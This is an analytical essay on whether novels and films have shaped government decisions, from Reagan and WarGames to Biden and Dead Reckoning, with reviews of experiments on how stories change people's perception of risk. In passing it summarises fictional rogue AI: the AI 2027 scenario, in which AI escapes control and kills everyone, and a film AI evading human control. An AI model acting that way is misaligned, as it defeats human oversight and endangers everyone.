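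The dates of the arms control proposals support Lettow's view. The treaty that Reagan signed with Gorbachev in 1987 abolished the two countries' land-based intermediate-range missiles. Reagan had already proposed this in November 1981, almost two years before he saw *The Day After*. The film can't have given him the treaty's central idea, though it could have made him more eager to reach a deal. Admirers of the film used to mention a White House telegram thanking its director, Nicholas Meyer, for his part in the agreement, but Meyer said in 2010 that the telegram was a myth.

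### Clinton and *The Cobra Event*

Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997) is about a terrorist attack with an engineered virus. In April 1998, Bill Clinton met scientists and Cabinet members to discuss biological terrorism. The terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, quoted in Time, wrote in 2006 that he did so "as a result of having read" the novel.

The story became public almost immediately. A cartoon by Rall (1998), in *Ted Rall for May 01, 1998*, attributed it to the White House and showed Clinton finding the book "far more frightening than the memo" and handing out $370 million. That August the New York Times reported that his interest in engineered germs came largely from the novel. MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) relied on that report to attack the government's plans as an exaggerated response to a work of fiction. Critics of biodefense spending had a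 motive to exaggerate the novel's influence because it made the spending look silly, just as admirers of *WarGames* tell the Reagan story to show how prescient the film was.

Clinton confirmed part of it. In an early 1999 interview with the New York Times, transcribed by the American Presidency Project, he brought up the novel unprompted and remarked that "sometimes people with an imagination are not wrong." He was particularly interested in Preston's account of his sources, which seemed "fairly credible" to him. He didn't say in the interview that the novel had led him to spend money.

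In May 1998, weeks after the meeting, Clinton announced a plan that included stockpiling medicines and vaccines for civilians. Congress began funding the stockpile the following year. It is now called the Strategic National Stockpile, and the country used it during the COVID-19 pandemic. The novel, the meeting and the announcement all came within a few months, compared with the 15 months between *WarGames* and NSDD-145.

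The administration was already worried about biological weapons, though, and the government had taken several precautions that did not depend on Preston. In 1995 a Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, and investigators learned that it had also tried to make germ weapons. Clinton signed a directive on terrorism that June. Congress passed a law in 1996 to train American cities for chemical and biological attacks, and in December 1997 the Pentagon announced that it would vaccinate all its troops against anthrax.

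A bookseller's notice republished as OODA Loop's *TRC Bookstores Recommends* repeats a rumor that the novel helped prompt two presidential directives, PDD-62 and PDD-63. The rumor is possible for PDD-62, which was about terrorism. A novel about a virus seems an unlikely explanation for PDD-63, which was about protecting infrastructure such as telephone networks and power grids and followed the report of a commission that Clinton had set up in 1996.

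The novel's best-supported effect is on the April meeting, which might not have happened that month without it. After that, the scientists probably mattered more. Crenshaw describes Clinton as impressed by their briefing, and their years of thinking about epidemics left them better placed than a novelist to recommend what to store. One of them, the Nobel-winning biologist Joshua Lederberg, had reportedly advised Preston on the plot. Like Ware, he reached the president partly through a thriller, but he also made his argument in person.

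### Hancock and *Contagion*

Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary during the COVID-19 pandemic, said that Steven Soderbergh's film *Contagion* (2011) had influenced his decisions. In the film, scientists develop a vaccine for a deadly virus, the government allocates doses by a lottery of birthdays, and kidnappers seize a World Health Organization doctor to get vaccine for their village.

In February 2021, a former adviser told Sky News that Hancock had expected a global scramble for vaccines and kept referring to the end of *Contagion*. Hancock then told LBC that the film had shown him that the most stressful moment comes after the vaccine arrives, when people argue about who gets it first. He said he had therefore insisted on ordering two doses for every adult and had asked early for clinical advice on whom to vaccinate first. He added that the film was not his main source of advice.

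This is better testimony than Reed's, because Hancock was describing his own reasons and connected a particular feature of the film with particular decisions. But he was speaking when Britain was vaccinating people much faster than the European Union, and a minister who claimed to have foreseen the scramble would get credit for the result. Nobody has published a memo from 2020 in which he cites the film.

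The dates fit his account. In May 2020, the government announced an agreement with AstraZeneca for 100 million doses of the vaccine that Oxford University was developing, and its vaccination advisory committee published its first advice on priority groups in June. But Britain had done both during the swine flu pandemic of 2009, before *Contagion* was made. The government had advance contracts for enough vaccine to give the whole population two doses, and the same committee listed priority groups. Officials who remembered 2009 would have recommended much the same plan.

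Hancock also did not decide alone. A Vaccine Taskforce led by the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, based in the business department rather than Hancock's, chose which vaccines to buy. If *Contagion* had an effect, it was probably to make him insist on more doses when others suggested fewer. That could matter a great deal in a pandemic, but it is nearly impossible to verify.

### Starmer, Vance and a Pentagon rebuttal

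More recent cases are easier to date because the politicians spoke in public within weeks. On March 13, 2025, Netflix released *Adolescence*, a British drama about a 13-year-old boy accused of murdering a girl from his school. Six days later, Prime Minister Keir Starmer told Parliament that he was watching it with his teenage children. On March 31 he hosted charities, young people and the show's makers at Downing Street and backed Netflix's plan to let secondary schools show it for free.

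Those two events were about the drama and would not have happened without it, but there is much less evidence that it affected the law. Parliament had passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, and the regulator was already bringing the Act's rules into force on a published timetable, which included new protections for children that summer. Starmer also said that no single policy lever would fix the problem. He mostly used the drama to get parents talking.

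Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. It describes month by month how companies might build superhuman AI. In one of its two endings, the United States races China and loses control of its AI, which kills everyone. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance answered that he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

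Vice President Vance volunteered that he had read the rogue AI scenario, but the administration's AI plan that July was about building faster and removing regulation, in line with what he had been saying before the scenario came out. Because the scenario depicts a race, it could arguably have increased his worry about China, but he had expressed that worry earlier as well.

Officials have also pushed back against films. In Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025), the military fires two interceptors at a nuclear missile heading for Chicago, and both fail. A character puts the chance of success at 61 percent. Bloomberg obtained an internal memo that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency wrote to prepare its leaders to rebut this portrayal. In it, the agency stated that its interceptors had hit every target in tests for more than a decade, but there had been only about four intercept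 tests since 2014. Over the program's whole history, the interceptors had hit a little more than half the time, so the film's figure was closer to the overall record. The agency treated the film as a threat to support for an expensive program, much as Reagan's staff had treated *The Day After*.

### Ranking the cases

The table ranks the cases by how strong the evidence is that the story prompted government action. It excludes events about the story itself, such as Starmer's reception for the makers of *Adolescence*. It also excludes *A House of Dynamite*, because officials were arguing against the film.

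| Rank and case | Who made the link, and when | Best-supported effect | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Reagan, *WarGames* | Cannon; later Kaplan, from participants and documents | Reagan questioned his advisers within four days | The directive began as a rewrite of Carter's |
| 2. Clinton, *The Cobra Event* | The press, within weeks of the meeting; Clinton praised the novel in 1999 | A meeting with scientists | Work on biological defense began earlier |
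| 3. Hancock, *Contagion* | Hancock, about nine months after the vaccine deal | Perhaps a larger order | Britain did the same in 2009 |
| 4. Reagan, *The Day After* | Reagan's diary, the same day, for his mood; later writers for policy | It depressed him | He had proposed abolishing the missiles in 1981 |
| 5. Starmer, *Adolescence* | Starmer, within a week | Public discussion | The law dated from 2023 |
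| 6. Biden, *Dead Reckoning* | Reed, probably 15 weeks after the screening | Perhaps a little more worry | Preparations were well advanced |
| 7. Vance, *AI 2027* | Vance, within seven weeks | He read it | Policy went the other way |

The ranking depends on whether the effect in question is on a leader's concern or on the content of a policy. *The Day After* would come first for concern, because a private diary entry written on the day of the viewing is better evidence than any later interview. None of the seven cases has strong evidence of an effect on policy content. Clinton might lose second place if the drafts of his biodefense plan became as accessible as those of NSDD-145, because the *WarGames* story seemed simpler before the CIA released its papers.

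Biden ranks low mainly because Reed described only Biden's state of mind. Reagan asked a question, Clinton called a meeting and Hancock named an order, and in each case outsiders can check whether it happened. A film can also more easily change a leader's mind about a danger that nobody has explained to him yet. Reagan seems to have known little about computer break-ins when he watched *WarGames*, whereas Biden's advisers had briefed him on AI for months before the likely date of the screening.

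### The films that left no anecdote

All these cases became known because somebody noticed a policy that followed a story. Nobody writes an article when a leader watches a film and nothing happens, so a list of famous examples can't show how often fiction influences policy, even if every example is true.

Reagan's records show some of the films that such stories leave out. The Reagan Library's dated list of films that he and his wife watched has 19 entries between mid-July and mid-December 1982, including *Rocky III*, *Sophie's Choice* and *Gregory's Girl*. On October 1 that year they watched *Who Dares Wins*, a thriller in which militants seize an American ambassador's residence and demand that the military fire a nuclear missile at a submarine base in Scotland. It is at least as alarming as *WarGames*, but there is no similar story about its effect on policy. According to the White House's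 *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), the Reagans watched *Return of the Jedi* two days before *WarGames*. Reagan had announced the missile defense program that his critics called Star Wars ten weeks earlier, and nobody credits the film with changing the program.

The full list has several hundred films from eight years, and only one of them, *WarGames*, has a well-known policy story attached. That share, well under one percent, isn't a fair estimate of fiction's influence, because most of the films were comedies, romances and old favorites that had nothing to teach a government. The list is also incomplete. Widescreenings' *When the Reagans screened ‘Reds’ at the White House* points out that it omits *The Day After*, which Reagan's diary proves he saw. A film could also have influenced him without anyone noticing, particularly if it only confirmed what he already thought.

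In the same answer in which Clinton praised *The Cobra Event*, he mentioned another novel, about terrorists shutting down telephone networks in the Northeast and Midwest. His directive on infrastructure dealt with that danger, so the match between book and policy is closer than in the rumor about Preston. Almost nobody repeats this example, perhaps because a telephone outage is less memorable than the gruesome virus in Preston's novel.

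Coincidence is also more likely than it seems. Screenwriters and governments tend to take up the same dangers at the same time because both follow the news, and a leader who watches a film a week is bound to see some that match his staff's current work. The Biden administration published one AI policy after another between October 2022 and October 2023, so if Biden saw an AI film at almost any point in that year, a major announcement would have followed soon after.

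A fairer test would start with every film a leader watched. Researchers could pick out the ones about public dangers without looking at what the government did next, then check whether it acted on those dangers more often in the months after the viewing than in the months before. Reagan's film list, daily logs and declassified files would make this feasible for him, but not for Biden, whose film nights at Camp David were not logged.

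## Experiments and surveys on whether fiction changes how people judge risk

Researchers can randomly assign ordinary viewers to watch different films, though they can't do this with a president. They have also surveyed audiences before and after famous films about nuclear war and climate disaster. The results can't establish whether watching *Dead Reckoning* at Camp David influenced Biden, but they give a rough idea of how much one story usually changes people's perception of risk, and how often people who become more worried also want a new policy.

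### Two ways a story could make a danger seem likelier

The availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973, is a mental shortcut in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Most of the people they asked thought that the letter K comes first in English words more often than it comes third. K is actually more common in third place, but it is much easier to recall words by their first letter.

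When asked how likely AI is to cause a military disaster, someone who has seen *Dead Reckoning* can picture the crew of the Sevastopol firing at a submarine that isn't there and the torpedo turning back toward them, while someone who hasn't may have nothing particular to imagine. The scene may make such a disaster seem more likely to viewers, although it contains no information about how likely one is.

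A danger can seem less likely because it is hard to picture. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching a disease. Those who imagined familiar symptoms, such as muscle aches and headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to.

Transportation is absorption in a story. Viewers absorbed in following the characters have little attention left for objections, so they may accept claims they would challenge in an article. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) had students read a story in which a psychiatric patient murders a little girl at a shopping mall. More absorbed readers agreed more with the story's implications, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom, and marked fewer false notes in the text. Telling readers that the story was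 fiction made little difference.

A viewer hoping that the crew will survive the submarine scene is unlikely to ask how a program could escape from a wreck on the seabed. They may leave the cinema with a vague belief that software can do that.

If availability matters most, a single striking clip should have much of the effect of a whole film, but if transportation matters most, the clip should have little effect without the characters and plot around it. Most studies of real films can't separate the two mechanisms, because a blockbuster has both striking scenes and a story.

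### Experiments with material about AI

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to watch a film about rogue AI and then asked how dangerous they think AI is. The closest experiments use headlines, articles and short written stories. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of English-language research up to 2025, concluded that science fiction's effect on laypeople's views of AI is complex and depends heavily on context.

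The largest experiments used headlines. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. The apocalyptic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. If the same is true of films, watching Mission: Impossible at Camp David could have made Biden more worried about rogue AI without making him less worried about cloned voices.

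In an online experiment, 170 Americans read one short article about either social networks where AI agents talk to each other or AI uses centered on people. Those who read about the networks were more likely to see AI as an existential threat, and the difference came mainly from heavy users of AI tools. The networks were real, so the effect did not depend on fiction.

Vivid stories seem to raise more concern about AI risk, as the availability heuristic predicts. The forum report *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a comparison of stories about AI harm, in which vividness explained the effect of identifiable victims on readers' concern. The most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed.

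The most detailed recent experiments are about dangers other than AI, but they test whether a story affects people more when it is about them, which matters for Biden's case. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a program that asks participants about their lives and then helps them write a story in which a policy failure happens to them. In the first experiment, cuts to medical training left the participant waiting 14 months to see a specialist. In the second, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted their daily life. The researchers randomly assigned 1,007 people in the first experiment and 894 in the second to write such a story, read an expert-written story on the same issue, or use the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

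The table shows how much higher the people who wrote about themselves scored than each of the other groups. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how spread out people's answers are.

| Outcome | Comparison group | Science funding | Satellite security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How close the danger feels | Read an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the danger feels | Wrote about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.90 |
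| Support for the policy | Read an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Wrote about something unrelated | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

A film is more like the expert's story, since everyone in the audience watches the same thing happen to somebody else. But Biden had also seen personal evidence, in the fakes of himself. If these results apply to him, the fakes probably made AI feel closer to his own life than the Sevastopol did. The film may have felt somewhat close too, since it has a scene in a setting he knew well, where intelligence chiefs brief Denlinger.

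Ashkinaze and colleagues also measured transportation, or how absorbed people were in what they wrote or read. When they pooled the two experiments and compared the personal stories with the expert ones, people's feeling that the issue touched their own lives accounted for most of the effect on attitudes that the model could explain. Absorption added almost nothing on its own. This is some, but not strong, evidence against transportation as the main explanation, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to feel close to an issue.

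People who knew little about a subject changed their views more. In the science funding experiment, the personal stories raised policy support among participants who were unfamiliar with the issue and had almost no effect on the rest. The satellite experiment showed the same pattern less clearly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found something similar at Harvard, where 89 people estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe before and after a public event on the subject. The average estimate rose by 6 percentage points, but 54 people didn't change theirs. Among the 15 who knew only a little beforehand, the average rose by 12 points. The event wasn't fiction, there was no comparison group, and people who attend such events aren't typical of the public.

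This evidence suggests that the film affected Biden, who had already had months of briefings, less than it would have affected a president who was new to AI. The experiment on AI social networks suggests the opposite, since heavy users of AI reacted most, but those users had not necessarily heard the arguments about its dangers.

### Killer robots and science fiction fans

In 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published the best-known experiment on films about dangerous machines. They wrote in Good Authority, a political science site, that they gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of Hollywood films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample answered before giving their opinions of autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, and half answered afterward. Young and Carpenter also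 tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" increased opposition to them.

Neither the phrase nor the reminder of the films made a significant difference across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had just answered the questions about films. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction.

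Young and Carpenter's experiment is often relevant to claims about *The Terminator*, but it randomized the wording and order of the questions and didn't show anyone a film. They found that reminding people of films they had already seen does little, which leaves open how a new film affects people right after they watch it. The result for heavy viewers is only a correlation, and people who seek out films about killer robots may already have disliked the idea of them.

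Other surveys find that science fiction fans view technology more favorably than other people do. The University of Delaware reported in 2020 that avid viewers were more likely to favor developing AI and to expect it to do more good than harm. Brewer and Cuddy surveyed 1,015 Americans for *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?* and found that people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of uploading human minds to computers. These findings don't necessarily conflict with Young and Carpenter's, since a fan can look forward to AI and still oppose arming it.

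In another experiment, psychologists showed participants either a feature film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a control film. Those who saw the robot film came away with a clearer idea of what humanoid robots are, and this was linked to more willingness to buy or use one. The results still held two weeks later. So some films about intelligent machines can make them more attractive.

Older polls suggest that few adults come to such films without having seen one before. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents hadn't seen any of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. It also cites a poll in which 58% said they got information about AI from movies, television and social media, but that figure is hard to use because it combines all three. By 2023, most Americans had probably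 been familiar with the idea of a rogue machine for years.

### What randomly assigned fiction does

The most useful experiments with real films and novels are about tyranny. Jones and Paris (2018) ran three in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*. In the first, they randomly assigned 272 American adults to read and watch excerpts from *The Hunger Games*, excerpts from *Divergent*, another series about rebellion in a future dictatorship, or nothing. Everyone then rated various actions against an unjust government from 0 ("never justifiable") to 100 ("always justifiable").

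The group that saw nothing rated armed rebellion 13 on average, and the *Hunger Games* group rated it 22. For violent protest, the averages were 12 and 20. In *How Dystopian Narratives Can Incite Real-World Radicalism*, an essay for general readers in The Critical Flame, the two researchers wrote that the fiction made people 8 percentage points more likely to say such acts could be justifiable. But the average position on the slider moved by about 8 points and stayed near the "never" end, which is different from 8 percent more people saying violence could be justifiable.

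The second experiment used college students and added a group that watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films. Those scenes had no significant effect, while *The Hunger Games* again did. This suggests that people were responding to the story's subject and that excitement alone wasn't enough. If so, any effect of *Dead Reckoning* on Biden's view of AI would have come from the scenes about the Entity, not the car chases.

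In the third experiment, another group read and watched real news about police attacking protesters in Thailand with tear gas and water cannons. Jones and Paris reported in a Good Authority article that the news had little effect, and that the *Hunger Games* group was 7 to 8 points more willing than the news group to justify violence. But the full results in their online appendix show that the *Hunger Games* group rated violent protest and armed rebellion only about 5 points higher than students who saw nothing, a gap that chance could explain in a sample of 155. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which look for change only in the predicted direction and make it easier to find a significant result.

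Even so, in the third experiment fiction had at least as much effect as journalism on a similar theme, which casts doubt on the assumption that real evidence must have affected Biden more than a film did. However, the journalism was about strangers in another country, while Biden's briefings included images of his own face.

### What cinema audiences report

Outside the laboratory, people choose what they watch, and that choice can explain much of the difference between viewers and non-viewers. A Big Think columnist made this point about *The Passion of the Christ*, which drew people who were already religious and strengthened their faith.

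The best-studied case is *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), a film in which global warming shuts down an ocean current and brings on a new ice age within days. The Yale researcher Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans a week before it opened and again about a month later. He reported that 83% of people who had seen the film were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. Viewers were also more likely to support climate policy. These differences remained after he adjusted for demographic and political factors, but the adjustments couldn't account for every reason people chose to see the film.

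Even if the film caused the whole gap, its effect on national opinion was small. Leiserowitz estimates that about a tenth of Americans saw it. A rise of 11 points among a tenth of the population raises the national figure by about one point, which is too small to detect in an ordinary opinion poll.

Two European teams questioned the same people before and after the film, which avoids comparing fans with everyone else. *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004) compared the answers of 1,118 cinemagoers in six German cities. Before the film, 41.8% thought climate change was very probable, and afterward only 25.7% did. Most of those who changed their minds moved down one step, to "rather probable." *Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) surveyed about 300 people in Norwich, England, who left more concerned about climate change but less inclined to believe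 that it would cause extreme events.

These results seem to contradict the American ones. One possible reason is that the American results came from comparing different people, and the viewers may have been more convinced to begin with. Another is that about nine in ten of the Germans already thought climate change was at least rather probable, so they had more room to move down than up. Reusswig and colleagues speculate that their audiences, who expected slow warming but saw a sudden ice age, transferred their doubts about the film to real climate change. Neither European study had a comparison group, so answering the same questions twice in one evening may also have affected the answers.

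A film can therefore make a danger feel worse and seem less likely at the same time. *Dead Reckoning* mixes plausible voice cloning with a machine that foresees the future, so a viewer could reasonably conclude that if this is what people mean by rogue AI, it will never happen. Reed's remark about "plenty more to worry about" would be compatible with that, since it concerned how bad things could get, not how likely they were.

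The 1983 broadcast of *The Day After* is a better test of a film's effect on a whole population, because so many people watched it. Overpeck (2012), in *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'*, gives it a 46 rating, meaning 46% of American homes with a television had it on. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after: The unexpected results of a televised drama*, conducted nationwide telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, some before it and some after. Opinion hardly moved, though many people had expected the film to turn the public against the arms race.

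Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterward. They reported that their findings contradicted the impression given by opinion polls. But they asked about different things than the polls did, such as how much people thought about nuclear war and whether they believed their own political actions could help prevent one. A film can plausibly change how much people think about a war without changing what they want the government to do, and Reagan's diary suggests roughly the same about him.

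### How big a typical effect is

*Meta-Analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives on Beliefs, Attitudes, Intentions, and Behaviors* (Kurt Braddock and James Dillard, 2016) combined the results of experiments on stories. Across 37 samples with 7,376 people, it estimated a correlation of r = 0.17 between receiving a story and holding beliefs consistent with it. A correlation of 0 would mean the story made no difference, and 1 would mean it decided what everyone believed. The correlations were 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behavior, though the behavior estimate came from only five samples.

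A correlation r is easy to picture with two groups of equal size, one that got the story and one that didn't, and a belief that exactly half of all these people hold. The share who hold it is then 50% + r/2 in the story group and 50% − r/2 in the other. With r = 0.17, the shares are 58.5% and 41.5%.

The story accounts for the belief of only about 17 in every 100 people in its audience, although 58% held it, because about 42% would have held it anyway. If the story pushed nobody in the opposite direction, the other 83 would have been on the same side without it. These figures also assume that opinion is evenly split overall. When most people already agree, the same correlation produces a smaller gap. Leiserowitz's 83% and 72%, for example, correspond to an r of about 0.13 if the two groups were the same size, so his result is a little below the average for stories in general.

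In the units of the earlier table, r = 0.17 is about 0.35 standard deviations. That is large enough to matter for a film with millions of viewers, but small compared with everything else that affects an opinion, since the story accounts for only about 3% of the variation in what people believe (0.17 squared). The average covers many subjects and kinds of story, so a particular film could have a much larger effect or none. Journals are more willing to publish experiments that find an effect, so the true average may be lower.

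These figures can't show how the film affected Biden in particular. They make it unsurprising that a film would affect him slightly, but unlikely that one would persuade someone to start taking AI seriously, as The A.V. Club's headline implied. Biden had also called AI's danger "enormous" two months before the film opened, which would put him among the people who already believed AI was dangerous.

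Most of this research covers a few hours or weeks, while Biden signed the order about 15 weeks after the most likely screening. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter (2007) found that false claims in a short story persuaded readers more after two weeks than immediately after reading, perhaps because they remembered the claims but forgot the source. The German team telephoned some of its cinemagoers about four weeks later but could match only 101 of them to their earlier answers. Leiserowitz planned a survey four months after the release, which would have been the closest parallel to Biden's case, but *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) describes only the first two surveys. Any estimate of how much of a film's effect remains after 15 weeks is therefore mostly a guess.

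### From worry to wanting a policy

In the experiments with personal stories, the stories made both dangers feel closer by almost exactly the same amount, but support for action rose much more on satellite security than on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security divides people less by party. They also switched to more sensitive policy questions for the second experiment, so part of the difference may come from that change.

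The emotion that a message arouses also affects how people respond to it. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, frightening messages about AI's existential risk raised people's sense of danger the most. Hopeful messages increased support for regulation the most, partly because they made readers think that regulation could work. Fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. If the same is true of films, a story in which the government is helpless and one man has to save everyone would frighten people but do little to interest them in reporting requirements.

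The German cinemagoers left the film less certain that climate change was coming but more willing to act against it, which shows that support for action can also rise without a rise in perceived probability. When asked about the film's message, 82% said that people should protect the climate to avoid a disaster, and only about one in ten said that nothing could be done. The film contains almost nothing about how to prevent climate change, so viewers supplied the idea of prevention themselves.

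People can also say they are concerned about a danger and want something done about it without caring very much. Leiserowitz's 2004 surveys found that many Americans were concerned about global warming but fewer actively worried about it. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* suggests that this helps explain why people tend to express high concern about the issue in polls but rank it low among national priorities. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes the same pattern for AI, with broad public support for strong regulation but a low ranking when people compare AI with other issues.

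Americans were already becoming more worried about AI before the Entity appeared. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed the public in late 2021 and in April and May 2023, and found that people felt significantly more threatened by AI in the second survey. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. The surveys ended in July, the month *Dead Reckoning* opened, so the film can have had little or no effect on the results. Americans' worry about AI that autumn was part of a trend that had started at least several months earlier, and Biden's own concern may have been part of it too.

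In Norwich, many viewers came out of *The Day After Tomorrow* strongly motivated to act on climate change, but Lowe and colleagues concluded that the public lacked information about what to do. If officials respond to stories as cinemagoers do, this obstacle is much smaller for a president, whose staff can turn a vague worry into a list of options.

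## Studies of officials: whether they respond to fiction as the public does

Nearly everyone in the audience studies was a student, a cinemagoer or an online respondent. A president hears from experts every week and signs texts that other people write, so a film that would worry a student might not worry him. No experiment seems to have shown officials a film and then measured what they thought. But political scientists have run many other experiments on both officials and ordinary citizens, which give a rough idea of whether the two groups react differently.

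### The same experiment on both groups

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer published the main comparison in 2022. He collected 26 studies in which researchers had run the same randomized experiment on members of the public and on what he called political elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers. The studies contained 162 treatments, such as a piece of information that only some participants saw. Kertzer compared each treatment's effect on the officials with its effect on the public.

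The two groups' reactions differed significantly in 39 of 162 tests, or 24%. About eight tests would look significant by chance even if officials and the public reacted identically, so Kertzer applied a standard correction for running many tests. That left 19 significant differences, or about 12%.

He also compared the foreign policy views of 5,741 leaders and 20,479 members of the public in American surveys from 1975 to 2018. The correlation between the groups' answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.80, depending on the year. After he adjusted for demographic differences, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Much of the gap between officials and the public therefore seems to come from who becomes an official, and less from how holding office changes their judgment.

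Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, checked the experimental result. They dropped 23 treatments that were placebos, nonpolitical or otherwise unsuitable, and combined similar ones from the same study. The share of significant differences rose to 23% after correction, so most comparisons still showed no clear gap.

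Their more serious worry was that most of the treatments had no significant effect on either group. Only 28 had one on the public and only 30 on officials. If a message affects neither group, the groups will look alike however different they are. Officials reacted differently from the public to 43% of the 28 treatments that affected the public, and to 63% of the 30 that affected officials.

Those two percentages probably overstate the gap, since choosing cases in which one group reacted strongly tends to pick out results that were partly luck. They also measure only the size of the difference, not whether officials were harder or easier to influence. I think Kertzer's study is decent evidence that officials aren't fundamentally different from the public, but weak evidence that they respond to any particular message in the same way.

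One experiment in his collection is a little closer to watching a film. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby (2018) gave newspaper opinion pieces to ordinary Americans and to people who work in policy and the media. The articles persuaded both groups, the public slightly more, and the effects lasted at least a month. More recently, Curtis Bram ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found that all three groups were about equally willing to entrench their own party's power. These experiments tested self-interest, so they are weak evidence about persuasion, but holding office again made little difference.

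None of this research covers heads of government, because they don't fill in surveys. A reasonable starting guess is that a film would affect Biden only slightly, about as much as it would affect a citizen of similar age, education and knowledge of AI.

### Stories as remembered experience

In *Synthetic Experiences* (2017), Daniel and Musgrave proposed a reason why fiction might affect officials. They argue that readers and viewers build a mental picture from a story, called a synthetic experience, which later affects their judgment much as a memory or a textbook would. International relations scholars tend to assume instead that people discard what they know to be fiction and keep the facts. According to the excerpts in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018), a synthetic experience can even displace factual information, because a story can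 make an unprecedented event feel natural.

The idea matters most for events that nobody has lived through. A general planning for a war in the Atlantic in 1986 had no memory of a war between nuclear powers, just as an official thinking about rogue AI in 2023 had none of an escaped system. If that official had seen *Dead Reckoning* and later read the abstract phrase "evasion of human control" in a draft, they might have pictured the Sevastopol's crew. Under Tversky and Kahneman's availability heuristic, the danger would then seem more likely. A synthetic experience would also give the official a sense of how the danger unfolds, including who gets fooled and what might stop it. Some of this would be wrong, such as the belief that recovering the original source code would let someone control the escaped copy.

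Daniel and Musgrave's main example is Tom Clancy, the American military thriller writer. Senator Dan Quayle cited Clancy's *Red Storm Rising* (1986), a novel about a non-nuclear war between NATO and the Soviet Union, as proof that anti-satellite weapons were useful. A congressman who wanted to support the shipping industry cited the novel's case for a strong merchant marine, which he thought had "more impact than all the charts and graphs we could pull together."

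Legislators like popular references, so those speeches may show only how they wanted to sound. The evidence about Reagan is better. The Independent's *Ronald Reagan 'prepared for historic Cold War meeting'* quotes a secret memo by Margaret Thatcher's private secretary, which records that Reagan strongly recommended *Red Storm Rising* to her for its picture of Soviet intentions and strategy. "He had clearly been much impressed by the book," the secretary wrote. The secretary worked for another government and was writing for a few readers, so he had no reason to embellish.

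Ben Griffin goes further in *The good guys win*, a dissertation on Reagan's use of fiction. He argues that novels and westerns were essential to how Reagan formed his view of the world and helped him sympathize with ordinary people behind the Iron Curtain. Daniel and Musgrave report Griffin's view that *Red Storm Rising* persuaded Reagan that the West could win without nuclear weapons, which gave him some of the confidence to propose abolishing them when he met Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986.

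The novel could have reassured Reagan that abolishing nuclear weapons was safe, but it didn't give him the idea. He had wanted to be rid of them for years, and Gorbachev had publicly proposed abolishing all of them in January 1986, months before the novel came out. Clancy also decided who won the novel's war, so its outcome wasn't evidence of how a real war would end.

Critics raised a broader version of this problem in a 2019 symposium on the article, *Popular Culture Matters* (Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues). David Sylvan pointed out that politicians may have read Clancy because they already agreed with him. Kathleen Brennan objected that Clancy was so famous among conservatives that the example only confirmed what everybody knew. Daniel and Musgrave replied that they had deliberately looked at the highest levels of government because skeptics would least expect to find an influence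 there. That answers Brennan fairly well but not Sylvan, since presidents, like anyone else, can choose books that suit them.

Sylvan's objection has less force for Biden's film night, because people don't usually choose a *Mission: Impossible* film for its view of AI policy, and Biden was relaxing, according to the Associated Press. The weakness in Biden's case is that there is no recorded reaction.

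### Why a president might react less, or more

Even if a president's mind works like anyone else's, he has usually heard about a danger before he sees it in a film. By the likely date of the screening, Biden had received months of briefings on AI, so the film had less room to increase his worry. His staff also wrote the order over months and sent it around agencies whose officials hadn't been at Camp David, so any vague unease from the film had many chances to fade before it could affect the text.

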